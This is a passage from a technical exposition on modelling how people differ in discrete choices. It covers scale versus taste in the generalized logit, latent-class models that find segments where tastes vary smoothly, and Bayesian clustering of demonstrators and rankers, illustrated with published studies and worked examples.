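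Suppose three commuters each place one weight on saving a euro and another on saving ten minutes. Anna's weights are (1, 2), Ben's are (2, 4) and Clara's are (2, 1). A new route is ten minutes faster and costs a euro more. Under the logit rule, Anna takes it 73 per cent of the time, Ben 88 per cent and Clara 27 per cent. Anna and Ben would each pay up to two euros to save ten minutes, while Clara would pay only 50 cents, so she trades money against time differently. Ben may care twice as much as Anna about both money and time, or he may have exactly her tastes and be less affected by whatever the model leaves out. With a thousand choices from each commuter, a researcher could estimate Ben's weights very precisely and still not know which explanation is right.

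A person with a low scale may still be choosing carefully. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define scale differences as differences in how strongly people respond to factors outside the model relative to those inside it. Anna might deliberately choose routes for their scenery, and a model that omits scenery could then give her a low scale. In sequential problems, differences in skill or planning can also look like differences in consistency.

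### A model with a separate scale parameter

From 1999 on, Jordan Louviere and other marketing researchers argued that much of the variation that mixed logit models attributed to taste was actually variation in scale. When they fitted weights to each person separately, a person's weights tended to be larger or smaller together. Estimation noise alone can produce some of this pattern, since a person who happens to make no inconsistent choices gets inflated estimates of several weights at once.

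Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, built a model with both kinds of difference in order to measure how much each contributes. Person n's weights are

β_n = s_n w̄ + γ η_n + (1 − γ) s_n η_n,

s_n = exp(−τ²/2 + τ z_n).

Here w̄ holds the average tastes, η_n is person n's normally distributed departure from them, and z_n is a standard normal draw. The term −τ²/2 keeps the average scale at 1. The important parameter is τ, which measures how much scale varies. If τ is zero, the model is the ordinary mixed logit with normal weights. If every η_n is zero, people differ only in scale. The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1 and controls whether scale also multiplies the personal departures. At γ = 0 the formula reduces to s_n × (w̄ + η_n), which is scale times taste.

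One of their surveys asked Ashkenazi Jews whether they would take tests for Tay-Sachs disease, cystic fibrosis, both or neither. A logit with the same weights for everyone had a log-likelihood of −3,717. Letting scale vary added one parameter and raised the log-likelihood to −3,223. The ordinary mixed logit reached −2,500 with 66 extra parameters, and the generalized model gained another 20 points with two more. Its estimate of τ was 0.45, with a standard error of 0.08. By this estimate, someone at the 90th percentile of scale has weights 57 per cent above the average, and someone at the 10th percentile has weights 46 per cent below it.

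Fiebig and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The generalized model had the best BIC in seven surveys, the scale-only model in three and the ordinary mixed logit in none.

The best argument for the generalized model comes from one of the pizza surveys, in which 328 people made 32 choices each. Twenty-four of them chose the pizza with fresher ingredients whenever the two differed in freshness, and 27 always chose the cheaper one. Others chose almost at random. A normal population distribution has thin tails, so shrinkage pulls people with extreme weights strongly towards the middle, even when each person has made 32 choices. The generalized model fitted both the extreme and the erratic choosers better.

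The two models also made different forecasts for individuals. In one scenario, one of two identical delivery services switched to fresh ingredients and charged $4 more. The generalized model predicted that 8 per cent of people would almost certainly choose that service and 5 per cent would almost certainly refuse it. The mixed logit placed almost nobody in either group. Yet the two models' forecasts of total demand were nearly identical in all ten surveys, so the generalized model's extra flexibility matters mainly to a firm that wants to know who will buy.

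### What the scale parameter absorbs

The better fit shows that the weights are not normally distributed. Hess and Rose, and later Hess and Train, argue that it does not show that people differ in consistency, and a little algebra supports them. Suppose tastes and scale are both lognormal and independent of each other. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, so for any two weights

Var(ln β₁) = Var(ln w₁) + τ²,

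Var(ln β₂) = Var(ln w₂) + τ²,

Cov(ln β₁, ln β₂) = Cov(ln w₁, ln w₂) + τ².

The data can determine the three quantities on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right. Adding attributes does not help, because there is always one more unknown than the data can determine. Nearly all applications of the generalized model avoid this problem by assuming that tastes are uncorrelated. With lognormal weights, this assumption makes the covariance on the right zero, so τ² equals the covariance on the left, whatever caused that covariance.

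Hess and Train give an example about buying efficient appliances. Some people respond strongly to both rebates and cheap financing, which makes the weights on the two positively correlated. Others dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation. Differences in scale raise it. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would combine all three effects, and nobody can work out from the choices how much each contributed.

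Hess and Rose demonstrate the problem with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people chose up to eight times between two routes that differed in time and cost. They fitted each version of the model with and without a separate random scale, and the table gives the log-likelihoods.

| Distribution of the two weights | No separate scale | Separate scale | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, uncorrelated | −9,663.6 | −9,367.5 | 296.1 |
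| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 | 136.4 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

The estimated variation in scale is large in the normal versions, but multiplying a normal weight by a lognormal scale also changes the shape of the distribution, which can improve the fit by itself. In the lognormal versions, the shape stays the same. There, τ fell from 1.86 (t-ratio 18) to 0.12 (t-ratio 0.4) when the tastes were allowed to correlate. The last three lognormal fits are the same model written in three ways, and the small differences between them come from simulation error. By the equations above, the covariance between the log weights in the correlated model without a separate scale should equal τ² in the uncorrelated model with one, and the estimates are 3.28 and 3.44.

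By the same algebra, a small estimate of τ does not prove that people are equally consistent. If the covariance of log tastes is −1 and the true τ² is 1, the two weights are uncorrelated and the estimate will be about zero.

Fiebig and colleagues had tested the method on simulated data, where BIC correctly indicated whether scale varied in 68 of 80 datasets. But in every dataset without scale variation, tastes were normally distributed. The test therefore shows that BIC can distinguish a normal distribution from the product of a normal and a lognormal, but not that it can distinguish varying scale from non-normal tastes.

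Another difficulty is that Fiebig and colleagues did not multiply the constants by scale. A constant is a person's general liking for an option, apart from its attributes. They left the constants unscaled because scaling them often made the estimates unusable, and they also argued that people may disagree about whether a constant is positive or negative. This is reasonable as a description of tastes, but Hess and Train object that if the multiplier leaves out the constants, it is no longer scale, since a less consistent person should have smaller weights on everything, including the constants.

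The two sides disagree more about what to call the result than about the mathematics. Fiebig and colleagues themselves describe random weights and varying scale as two ways of specifying how weights differ. The model is a useful, parsimonious way to allow for extreme and erratic choosers, but τ does not measure consistency.

### Different restrictions suit different data

Michael Keane and Nada Wasi, two of the model's creators, later compared it with a wider set of rivals on ten datasets in *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012). By BIC, the generalized model was best on four datasets, the scale-only model on three, and a mixture of several normal distributions on the other three. The mixture has no scale parameter, but it also captured extreme and random choosers better than the ordinary mixed logit did, so the presence of such choosers is weak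 evidence for a separate scale. The published version added a sixth model and concluded that none dominated the others.

Keane and Wasi found that a full covariance matrix fitted best on some datasets, correlation of the scale type on others, and no correlation on the rest. With six weights, a full matrix has fifteen correlations to estimate, while the standard generalized model has one parameter for all of them. Hess and Train conclude that the one-parameter model is often good enough, but that an analyst has to test it on the data at hand.

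If the weights were lognormal and differences in scale caused all the correlation among them, every pair of log weights would have the same covariance. With three or more weights, an analyst can test this by comparing a model restricted in this way with one that has a full covariance matrix. If the data do not reject the restriction, the analyst can conclude only that scale differences could have produced the pattern of correlations by themselves. Hess and Train add that the test may also fail to reject the restriction because the data contain too little information to reveal any other pattern.

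### Ratios and willingness to pay

Scale cancels when we divide one weight by another. Anna and Ben both have a ratio of 2, so both would pay two euros for ten minutes, whichever explanation of Ben's larger weights is right. Clara's ratio is 0.5, so she would pay fifty cents. Because scale cancels, willingness to pay is the natural way to compare what people want, provided the model includes price.

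Some analysts estimate these amounts directly by rewriting a traveller's utility as

utility = −b × (cost + v × time),

where v is the value of time and b is the weight on money. This is called willingness-to-pay space. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, shows that it is the same model in different units. With fixed weights, the two forms give identical fits, estimates and standard errors. With lognormal weights, they remain identical as long as the analyst estimates a full covariance matrix in both.

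The two "spaces" differ when the analyst assumes independence. If the weight on cost (b) and the value of time (v) are independent, people who are more sensitive to cost also tend to be more sensitive to time, because the weight on time is b × v. If the weights on cost and time are independent instead, people who are more sensitive to cost tend to have a lower value of time. Researchers who report that one space fits better are comparing assumptions like these.

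Many papers call b the scale parameter, but Hess argues that this is misleading. Suppose Anna's income falls, so each euro matters twice as much to her, while her weight on time stays the same. Her weights become (2, 2), so b doubles and her value of ten minutes falls to one euro. Ben also has b = 2, but he values ten minutes at two euros. A larger b can therefore come from greater consistency or greater sensitivity to price.

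A wrong assumption about scale can distort the estimated value of time, even though scale cancels from the ratio of the time and cost weights. In the Danish data, the logit with fixed weights put the value of time at 37.91 kroner an hour, while the scale-only model put it at 8.65. Ignoring correlation between the two weights also exaggerates how much people differ. Hess and Rose's lognormal estimates imply that someone one standard deviation above the median (on the log scale) values time at 4.7 times the median. If the weights cannot correlate, the multiple is 7.7, because differences that both weights share then appear as differences in how people trade time against money.

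Calculating average willingness to pay also requires a price weight that stays away from zero. In the standard generalized model, the price weight can be positive for some people and negative for others. Hess and Train point out that the average is then undefined.

The ratio is the wrong quantity for some purposes, such as forecasting choices. In the pizza survey, the generalized model predicted that 39 per cent of people would choose a gourmet pizza costing $4 more, but it estimated that only 20 per cent were willing to pay more than $4 extra for one. People with small weights choose almost at random, so many of them take the expensive pizza even though it is worth less than $4 extra to them. Forecasts of similar choices depend only on the product of taste and scale, so the two don't need to be separated.

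When it matters whether people differ in taste or in consistency, separating the two requires outside information. Hess and Rose suggest explaining scale with measured characteristics of people or tasks, or adding a second source of data about each person. For people who rate language-model answers, response times could be one such source. Such variables can still pick up differences in taste. Fiebig and colleagues tried personal characteristics and measures of task complexity, with little success.

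### Comparing choices with stated values

Researchers often measure the same risk preference in two ways. They ask people to choose between a lottery and a sure amount, and they ask what sure amount would be worth as much as the lottery. People usually seem more risk-averse when they choose than when they state a value, and many psychologists have concluded from this gap that stable preferences do not exist. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that stable preferences could produce the same gap if choices and valuations contain different amounts of noise.

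In their model, person i has a true value y_i* for the lottery and states a value of y_i* plus some noise. In a choice, the person takes the sure amount if it exceeds y_i* plus a different noise term. Suppose true values average $20 with a standard deviation of $5, and the noise has a standard deviation of $5 in valuations and $10 in choices. If the sure amount is $15, 33 per cent of people take it but only 24 per cent state a value below $15, so people look more risk-averse when choosing. If it is $25, 67 per cent take it and 76 per cent state a value below $25, so they look less risk-averse when choosing. The two methods agree only at $20, even though each person's true value is the same in both.

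This example, like the generalized logit, assumes that noise is independent of preferences. Without that assumption, larger gaps are possible. For example, half the people might prefer the sure amount and always choose it, but state values almost at random. The other half might prefer the lottery and always value it above the sure amount, but choose at random. The group as a whole would then choose the sure amount 75 per cent of the time but value it above the lottery only 25 per cent of the time. Independence rules this out because it requires the noise distribution to be the same whatever people prefer.

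If we assume only that noise is symmetric, stable preferences can still produce three quarters of all possible combinations of the two percentages. Adding independence reduces this to two thirds. Assuming that preferences are also symmetric reduces it to half, because both percentages must then be on the same side of 50.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 experiments from earlier studies and 424 from two recent ones. The table shows how often the tests rejected stable preferences at the 5 per cent level.

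| Assumptions | Earlier experiments | Recent experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical noise in choices and valuations | 56% | 56% |
| Symmetric noise | 3% | 0% |
| Symmetric noise, independent of preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| The same, with symmetric preferences | 20% | 12% |

The low figures are not strong evidence that preferences are stable, because these tests have little power. The recent experiments allow more demanding tests because they collected choices and valuations from the same people. One such test relies on shrinkage. Someone who values a lottery at $15 when the average valuation is $20 has probably understated what it is worth to them, so they should choose a sure $15 over the lottery less than half the time. In the data, people whose stated value was close to a sure offer below the average took the offer 55 per cent of the time. For offers above the average, the model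 predicts that such people accept more than half the time, and they accepted 63 per cent of the time.

Also assuming that preferences and both kinds of noise are normally distributed, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable average preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of experiments. Choices showed more risk aversion than valuations in roughly half the groups, and less in the other half. Choices were also about twice as variable as valuations. If preferences are in fact stable, the covariance between the two measures equals the variance of preferences. At the median estimates, this is about half the variance of valuations and a sixth of the variance underlying choices.

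A rejection may also mean that one of the other assumptions is wrong. The stated values were skewed, with a median $2.77 above the mean, which casts doubt on the assumption of symmetry. If experimenters asked each person the same questions many times, they could measure that person's noise directly instead of assuming that it is unrelated to the person's preferences.

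## Latent classes: sorting consumers and demonstrators into types

Random-coefficient models let tastes vary continuously across people. A latent-class model instead assumes that each person belongs to one of a few types, and that everyone of the same type has the same weights. Marketing departments like this because it is easier to design tariffs for three customer segments than for a continuous range of tastes. But nobody observes the types, so the analyst has to infer how many there are, what weights each one has and who belongs to it. The model will also sort people into types when their tastes actually vary continuously.

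### The latent-class logit

Suppose the population has Q classes. Class q has weights β_q and makes up a share π_q of the population. As in the random-coefficient logit, P(y | β) is the probability that someone with weights β makes the whole sequence of choices y. Averaging over the classes replaces the integral with a sum:

P(y) = π₁ P(y | β₁) + … + π_Q P(y | β_Q).

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person with choices y belongs to class q:

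P(class q | y) = π_q P(y | β_q) / P(y).

The toy population from the electricity section was a latent-class model with three equal-sized classes, whose weights were 0, 1 and 2. The household that picked the richer option twice belongs to these classes with probabilities 0.16, 0.34 and 0.50, which give its conditional mean of 1.34. Latent-class models therefore also shrink estimates, but they pull each person's estimate towards the weights of the most likely classes.

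To estimate the weights and shares, analysts often use expectation-maximization (EM), which Greene, in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, sets out as a loop. It starts from a guess at every class's weights and share, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Compute each person's membership probabilities under the current guess.
2. Refit each class's weights to everyone's choices, counting each person in proportion to their probability of belonging to that class. Set each share to the average membership probability.

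In the second step, the household above would count as 0.16 of a person in the first class, 0.34 in the second and 0.50 in the third. The starting weights must differ between classes, because classes that start out identical stay identical. The loop can also stop at a solution that is better than any nearby one but not the best overall, so analysts usually run it from many starting points.

Greene demonstrates the method on simulated data from 400 shoe buyers who made eight choices each. The buyers came from three classes with shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, which the model estimated at 51, 24 and 26 per cent. The largest class had a weight of 3.03 on fashion and about zero on quality. Another had 2.72 on quality and about zero on fashion, and the third cared about both. Eight choices per person were enough here because the classes had very different preferences and Greene specified the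 correct number of classes in the model.

### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class never worsens the best achievable fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. The usual one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which we met in the dispute over scale:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + K ln N,

where K is the number of parameters and N the number of observations. The analyst fits models with one class, two classes and so on, and keeps the one with the lowest BIC. In the shoe data, going from one class to three raised the log-likelihood from −4,158.5 to −3,649.1 and the number of parameters from 4 to 20. With N = 3,200 choices, BIC falls from 8,349 to 7,460, so it clearly prefers three classes to one. (Some analysts count people instead of choices, which lowers the penalty per parameter from 8.1 to 6.0 in this case.)

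An ordinary likelihood-ratio test is less suitable because, as Greene notes, its degrees of freedom are uncertain. If a class has a share of zero, its weights can take any value without affecting the fit, which violates an assumption of the test.

BIC only compares the candidate models. If all of them divide the population into classes, BIC can show how many classes describe the data best, but not whether the population really has classes.

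### How a smooth spread of tastes becomes segments

For example, suppose people's true weights on one attribute follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. There are no types, and the most common weight is 1. Each person makes about sixteen choices, so their estimated weight has an error variance of about 1, as in the first section. To keep the calculation simple, we treat the estimation errors as normal with a known variance.

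Fitting two classes to these people gives weights of about 0.05 and 1.95, with half the population in each class. Neither is the most common weight in the population, though an analyst would naturally call the classes "indifferent" and "enthusiasts".

Each extra class adds two parameters, a weight and a share, so it improves BIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than ln N. For each number of classes, the table shows how far the best model falls short of the true distribution, and roughly how many people are needed for that model to have a better BIC, on average, than the best model with one class fewer.

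| Classes | Log-likelihood lost per person | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.153 | – |
| 2 | 0.010 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 700 |
| 4 | under 0.001 | 10,000 |

So we would find two segments in a survey of 100 people and three in a survey of 1,000, even though the population has none. More choices per person also increase the number of segments. With sixty-four choices each, the error variance drops to a quarter, and the lowest BIC in the survey of 1,000 would be at four or more classes. Better data therefore add segments instead of bringing the estimate closer to the truth.

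The membership probabilities don't reveal the problem either, because the model calculates them by assuming that the classes exist. In the two-class model with sixteen choices per person, 41 per cent of people belong to one of the two classes with a probability above 0.9. With sixty-four choices, the figure is 78 per cent.

The variation in this example is real, whereas the haters and enthusiasts in the first section came from noise alone. If everyone had the same weight, BIC would usually select one class. The model is wrong only about the shape of the variation. This is harmless for some purposes, and Greene describes classes partly as a discrete approximation to a continuous distribution. But it matters to a company that designs one tariff for the indifferent and another for the enthusiasts, because most of its customers are somewhere in between.

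Lubke and Neale (2006) studied the same problem by simulation. They generated responses from models with classes, continuous factors (underlying traits that people have to different degrees) or both, and then fitted each kind of model to the data. An analysis that allowed only classes could find too many classes when continuous factors made the responses vary together, and one that allowed only factors could find too many factors when the population had classes.

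Their remedy was to fit both kinds of model and compare them, which usually identified the right one. About 75 people per class were enough when the classes were far apart, but closer classes needed about 200. In the example above, this remedy works at any sample size, at least on average, because a normal distribution fits better than two classes and needs only two parameters (its mean and variance) instead of three.

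These conditions are favourable because the true model was always among the candidates. If tastes are continuous but skewed, and the only continuous candidate is a normal distribution, a latent-class model can outperform it by approximating the skew. In the electricity survey, the normal distribution fit poorly, so a latent-class model that outperformed only the normal model would have been weak evidence of customer types.

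### A vaccine survey with no clear number of classes

In *Is It Sufficient to Select the Optimal Class Number Based Only on Information Criteria*, Czine, Balogh and colleagues (2024) tried several numbers of classes on data from a 2021 survey. In the survey, 1,011 people in Debrecen, Hungary, each made eight choices among three hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines and the option of refusing them all. The vaccines differed in country of origin, effectiveness, side effects and length of protection. The researchers fitted ordinary latent-class models and a hybrid in which preferences could also vary within a class, following a normal distribution.

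The detailed comparison covered models with two, three and four classes. BIC favoured four classes for the ordinary model and three for the hybrid, while the share of statistically significant weights favoured three and two respectively. BIC for the ordinary model kept falling up to seven classes, so the choice of four partly reflects where the detailed comparison stopped.

The classes were not stable. With two classes, the ordinary model split people 32 to 68 and the hybrid split them 49 to 51. The two models did not find the same groups at any number of classes. Some of the estimated trade-offs between vaccine attributes changed sign with the number of classes. In the three-class hybrid, one class held 21 per cent of people and had no significant weights. It may consist of people who answered haphazardly, in which case it differs from the others more in how consistently its members answered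 than in what they preferred.

Czine and colleagues recommend that analysts not rely on information criteria alone, but also check the share of significant weights, whether the weights make sense, and whether the trade-offs stay similar as the number of classes changes. I find checking the trade-offs more useful than checking significance. Significance depends on how many people are in a class, so a small but real class can fail that test, while both of the invented classes in our example would pass it in a large enough survey. A reviewer made a more basic objection in the paper's published review record, which was that nobody knows the true number of classes in real data, so the survey cannot show which criterion gets it right.

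The hybrid model had a lower BIC than the ordinary one at two, three and four classes, and most of its estimates of variation within the two classes were significant. This suggests that people in the same class had different tastes, whereas the ordinary model assumes they have the same ones. It also fits our example, where choosing the number of classes by BIC leads to more and more of them because the ordinary model has no other way to represent a smooth spread of tastes.

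Using too few classes can also be a problem. *Implications of heterogeneity in discrete choice analysis*, a dissertation using simulations with a known number of classes, found that models with fewer classes than the truth tended to underestimate welfare measures, which put a value on what people gain from a change. Estimates from models with the true number were unbiased but could be less accurate, presumably because each class had less data behind it.

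### Grouping demonstrators by reward

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem with less data per person. A demonstrator may provide only a few trajectories, each a record of the states they passed through and the actions they took. Fitting a separate reward to each demonstrator then gives very noisy estimates, but a single reward fitted to all of them may not describe any of them. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, group the trajectories by reward and estimate the number of groups at the same time.

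Their model puts a Dirichlet-process prior on the clusters. Under this prior, if trajectories are assigned one at a time, each joins an existing cluster with a probability proportional to the number of trajectories already in it, or starts a new cluster with a probability proportional to a constant α. For example, if α = 1 and the first nine trajectories form clusters of six and three, the tenth joins the larger cluster with probability 0.6, joins the smaller with probability 0.3 and starts a new one with probability 0.1. Each new cluster's reward weights are drawn from a common prior. Within a cluster, actions follow the softmax rule, with Q computed from that cluster's reward.

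No formula gives the best grouping directly, so Choi and Kim use a sampler that changes the grouping bit by bit:

1. Take one trajectory and propose a cluster for it using the probabilities above. If the proposal is a new cluster, draw its reward from the prior.
2. Compare how probable the trajectory is under the proposed cluster's reward and under its current one. Move it if the proposed reward explains it better. If the proposed reward makes the trajectory only a fifth as probable, move it with probability 0.2.
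3. After going through all the trajectories, adjust each cluster's reward. Take a small step towards rewards that better explain the cluster's trajectories, add some random noise, and accept or reject the result by a similar rule.
4. Repeat many times and record the groupings and rewards along the way.

The recorded samples show how uncertain the grouping is. They also help estimate a new demonstrator's reward. The estimate averages the existing clusters' rewards with a reward fitted to the new trajectory alone, weighting each by how well it explains that trajectory. This averaging again shrinks the estimate, here towards several centres.

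People often say that this method does not need the number of clusters in advance. That is true, but α still expresses an expectation about it. Before seeing any data, the expected number of clusters among M trajectories is

α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + M − 1).

For twenty trajectories this is about 3.6 if α = 1 and 8.5 if α = 5.

In a driving simulation, Choi and Kim created three drivers and recorded three trajectories of each. One liked to drive fast in the left lane, another liked to drive fast in the right, and the third liked to drive slowly and hit other cars. Over ten datasets, the sampler found 3.1 to 3.3 clusters on average, depending on the prior for the rewards. A driver acting on the estimated reward instead of the true one would lose about 0.35 in value, compared with 0.52 when they fitted each trajectory separately. The loss was 4.53 with an EM method that could use up to three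 classes, because it often got stuck and merged drivers who wanted different things.

Pooling helped less when data were scarce. In a small grid world with three reward functions, when there were few trajectories per reward, the clustering was poor and the estimated rewards were about as bad as those from separate fits. Grouping people requires some idea of what each person wants, which a short trajectory may not provide.

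### Right number of groups, wrong members

Choi and Kim also recorded four styles of playing the video game *Mario Bros.*, with three trajectories each. The expert collected coins and killed enemies, a second player only collected coins, a third only killed enemies, and the fourth avoided both. The sampler sorted the trajectories into five clusters. It grouped one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert's three, which Choi and Kim count as the only mistake. It also put one of the enemy killer's trajectories in a cluster of its own.

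The adjusted Rand index gives a stricter score. It looks at pairs of trajectories and asks whether both groupings, the true one and the estimated one, put the pair together:

index = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (average of the two groupings' pairs − number expected by chance).

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random grouping. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs. Of these, 12 pairs come from the same player, 11 fall in the same one of the five clusters, and 8 do both. Random clusters of the same sizes would share 12 × 11 / 66 = 2 pairs on average. The index is therefore (8 − 2) / (11.5 − 2) = 0.63, where 11.5 is the average of 12 and 11. This looks much worse than a single mistake in twelve.

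Katupilla and Lakshminath tested a version of Choi and Kim's method on demonstrators of known type in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (July 2026). The demonstrators moved around a 10 × 10 grid containing coloured objects. One type liked to be near red objects and away from blue ones, and the other had the opposite tastes. Each type supplied ten trajectories of twenty steps. After 500 sweeps (rounds of updating all the groups and rewards), the sampler had found two clusters and sorted all twenty trajectories correctly, for an index of 1.0.

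That result was somewhat fragile. In other runs with the same settings but only 300 sweeps, the sampler ended with three clusters and an index of 0.46. Katupilla and Lakshminath explain that the sampler needs more time to leave an intermediate solution. But their successful run reached two clusters after about 250 sweeps, so the random starting point may also matter. Several long runs from different starting points would show how much it matters.

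The sampler also sorted the demonstrators perfectly without estimating their rewards accurately. The average distance between each true reward and the nearest estimated one, after scaling to length 1, was 1.36. If both rewards were scaled, this is a poor result, since two unrelated rewards with many weights would be about 1.41 apart. A single reward fitted to everyone did slightly better, at 1.19. Sorting only requires that one cluster's reward explain the red-lovers better than the other's does, and many inaccurate rewards meet that condition.

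Katupilla and Lakshminath then added a third type, which liked black objects and avoided green ones. They report that the sampler found three clusters in all runs, but the index was only 0.58. Trying other values of α did not help. The grid contained no blue objects, so demonstrators meant to seek blue could only avoid red. They could therefore wander over most of the grid, including the areas preferred by the demonstrators who liked black.

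Only one of the first twenty randomly generated grids they checked had red, black and blue objects, and the index on that grid was 0.48. The sampler found three clusters for a while, then kept merging those who preferred blue with those who preferred black, so even the number of clusters was not stable on this grid.

A method can easily find the right number of clusters but put demonstrators in the wrong ones, because the two results depend on different evidence. A few unmistakable trajectories of each type are enough to establish that there are three clusters, but every trajectory has to be distinctive for all of them to be sorted correctly. Suppose thirty demonstrators belong to three types of ten, and a sampler sorts the first type perfectly but swaps three members of the second with three of the third. It finds three clusters and places 24 of the 30 demonstrators correctly, but its adjusted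 Rand index is only 0.55. Assigning the demonstrators to three groups at random would also give the right number of clusters, with an index of about 0.

More demonstrators would improve the estimated rewards of each cluster, but would do little to identify the type of a demonstrator whose twenty steps fit two rewards equally well. That would require more steps from the same person, or a grid in which the two types behave differently.

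### A favourable result with rankings

*Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli, 2026) uses a Dirichlet-process prior to cluster people by how they rank items. In the Mallows model, each cluster has a consensus ranking, and the probability of a person's ranking falls exponentially with its distance from that consensus. A precision parameter controls how closely members follow the consensus.

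The researchers simulated 100 people in three clusters of 50, 25 and 25, with 30 items to rank. They gave the model only about the top eight items of each person's ranking in 30 datasets, and about thirty comparisons between pairs of items in another 30. The table compares the model's results with those of an ordinary mixture model. To choose the number of clusters for the ordinary model, the researchers fitted two to six and looked for a bend in a plot of how tightly the clusters fit.

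| | Top eight items | Thirty comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right number, Dirichlet process | 93% | 87% |
| Right number, ordinary mixture | 57% | 33% |
| Index when the Dirichlet process had the right number | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Index on the same datasets, ordinary mixture told the number | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the method. When it found the right number of clusters, it grouped people as well as a model that had been given that number. The remaining errors come mostly from people who revealed too little about their preferences, which no clustering method can fix. The first two rows make the method look slightly better than it is, because in a quarter of the datasets the plot for the ordinary mixture had no clear bend, and the researchers counted these as failures to choose the number of clusters.

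Dirichlet-process models often report too many clusters, as Zuccato and colleagues point out. They therefore record how often each pair of people share a cluster across the samples, then choose one grouping that summarises these frequencies. Their prior also strongly favours few clusters, because they set the constant that corresponds to α at 0.025, which implies an expected 1.1 clusters among 100 people. This makes it more convincing that their ranking model found three. Katupilla and Lakshminath used 5, which implies an expected 8.5 clusters among their twenty trajectories.

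All of the simulated people came from distinct clusters, so the study does not test how the method handles preferences that vary smoothly. The researchers also applied the method to film ratings by 206 people, where the true number of clusters is unknown. It found two clusters, with a probability of about 98 per cent. Members of one cluster were older on average than members of the other (32 against 26) and more often women (about 30 per cent against 12).

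This difference is good evidence that the ratings contain more than noise, since the model was not given anyone's age or sex. But if taste in films shifted gradually with age, dividing people into two groups would produce the same kind of difference. The model and an ordinary two-cluster mixture both gave the correct order an average probability of 0.68 on held-out comparisons. The researchers did not report predictions from a model with one cluster or with continuous tastes, so we cannot tell whether using two types improved the predictions.

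### What would be evidence of real types

The most direct evidence for distinct types is a gap between groups of people's estimated weights. If the types are distinct, collecting more choices from each person makes the estimates gather around a few values, with few people in between, and the number of classes selected by BIC stops growing. If tastes vary smoothly, the space between the classes stays full and the number selected keeps growing.

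Researchers can also test whether people stay in the same class when they answer new questions. This is a weaker test than it seems, because people with stable but continuous tastes will often stay in the same class too. The table compares the population from our example, which has no types, with one that has two real types at 0.05 and 1.95. It shows how many people land in the same class both times when we assign everyone to their more probable class in two separate sessions (guessing would give 50 per cent).

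| Choices per session | Continuous tastes | Two real types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 67% | 72% |
| 64 | 80% | 94% |

With sixteen choices per person, the two populations look nearly the same. Finding that two thirds of respondents stayed in their class shows that people differ, but it is almost no evidence about whether they come in types. With sixty-four choices, the difference between the populations is large enough to be useful. Neither test is possible when each rater compares only one pair of chatbot answers.

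The third kind of evidence is prediction, where the result depends on which model the mixture is compared with. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted mixtures of orderings to the repeated choices of seven language models. The mixtures generally predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ordering did. But several components also appeared on factual questions, such as which of two cities has more people. For one model, two components ranked Denver third by population, while the main component ranked it 41st. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as structured confusion about particular items. Better prediction than a single ordering therefore shows that choices vary systematically, but the variation could come from distinct values, confusion or a continuous spread.

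A stronger test compares classes with a flexible continuous model. *The Latent Structure of Interpersonal Problems* made this comparison in four samples, using psychological data on people's difficulties with one another. Continuous models predicted better than any number of classes and also fitted better, especially when the traits could have non-normal distributions. The rules for choosing the number of classes disagreed: one gave very few, and the others gave the most complex model available. The researchers concluded that the classes were most likely artificial.

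## Risk attitudes measured twice: pooling and the ranking of people

The electricity customers answered all their questions in one sitting, so we cannot tell how much of a household's apparent taste would have lasted until the following week. Testing the same people twice shows this, and it also tests hierarchical estimation. If pooling information across people removes noise, it should make a person's estimates from two sessions agree better. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014) checked this for choices between lotteries in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, and the answer depended on how they measured agreement.

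### Two sessions of lotteries

The data come from an earlier experiment in which 64 people attended two sessions, one week apart. In each session, people made 138 choices between lotteries, and 38 of the choices appeared in both sessions. The outcomes ranged from losing €1,000 to winning €1,200. After each session, the experimenters played out one of the chosen lotteries and paid an amount proportional to the result.

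One of the two models was cumulative prospect theory, psychologists' best-known account of choice under risk. It gives a gain of x a value of x^α, where α is outcome sensitivity. When α is below 1, a second €100 adds less value than the first, so people are cautious about gambling for gains. Another parameter sets how much losses count relative to gains, and four describe how people distort probabilities. The last parameter, choice sensitivity (θ), multiplies the difference in value between two lotteries in the logit rule. It is the inverse of σ, so it plays the role of scale. The other model, transfer of attention exchange (TAX), has four parameters, including an outcome sensitivity and a choice sensitivity.

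Scheibehenne and Pachur estimated both models separately for each person, with flat priors over a broad range, and then again with a hierarchical model for each session.

They measured absolute change with the coefficient of variation. This is the standard deviation, across people, of the change in a parameter between sessions, divided by the parameter's average value. Pooling lowered this coefficient for both models. But it made no clear difference to most test-retest correlations, and it lowered the correlation for θ in both models. In TAX, that correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.29.

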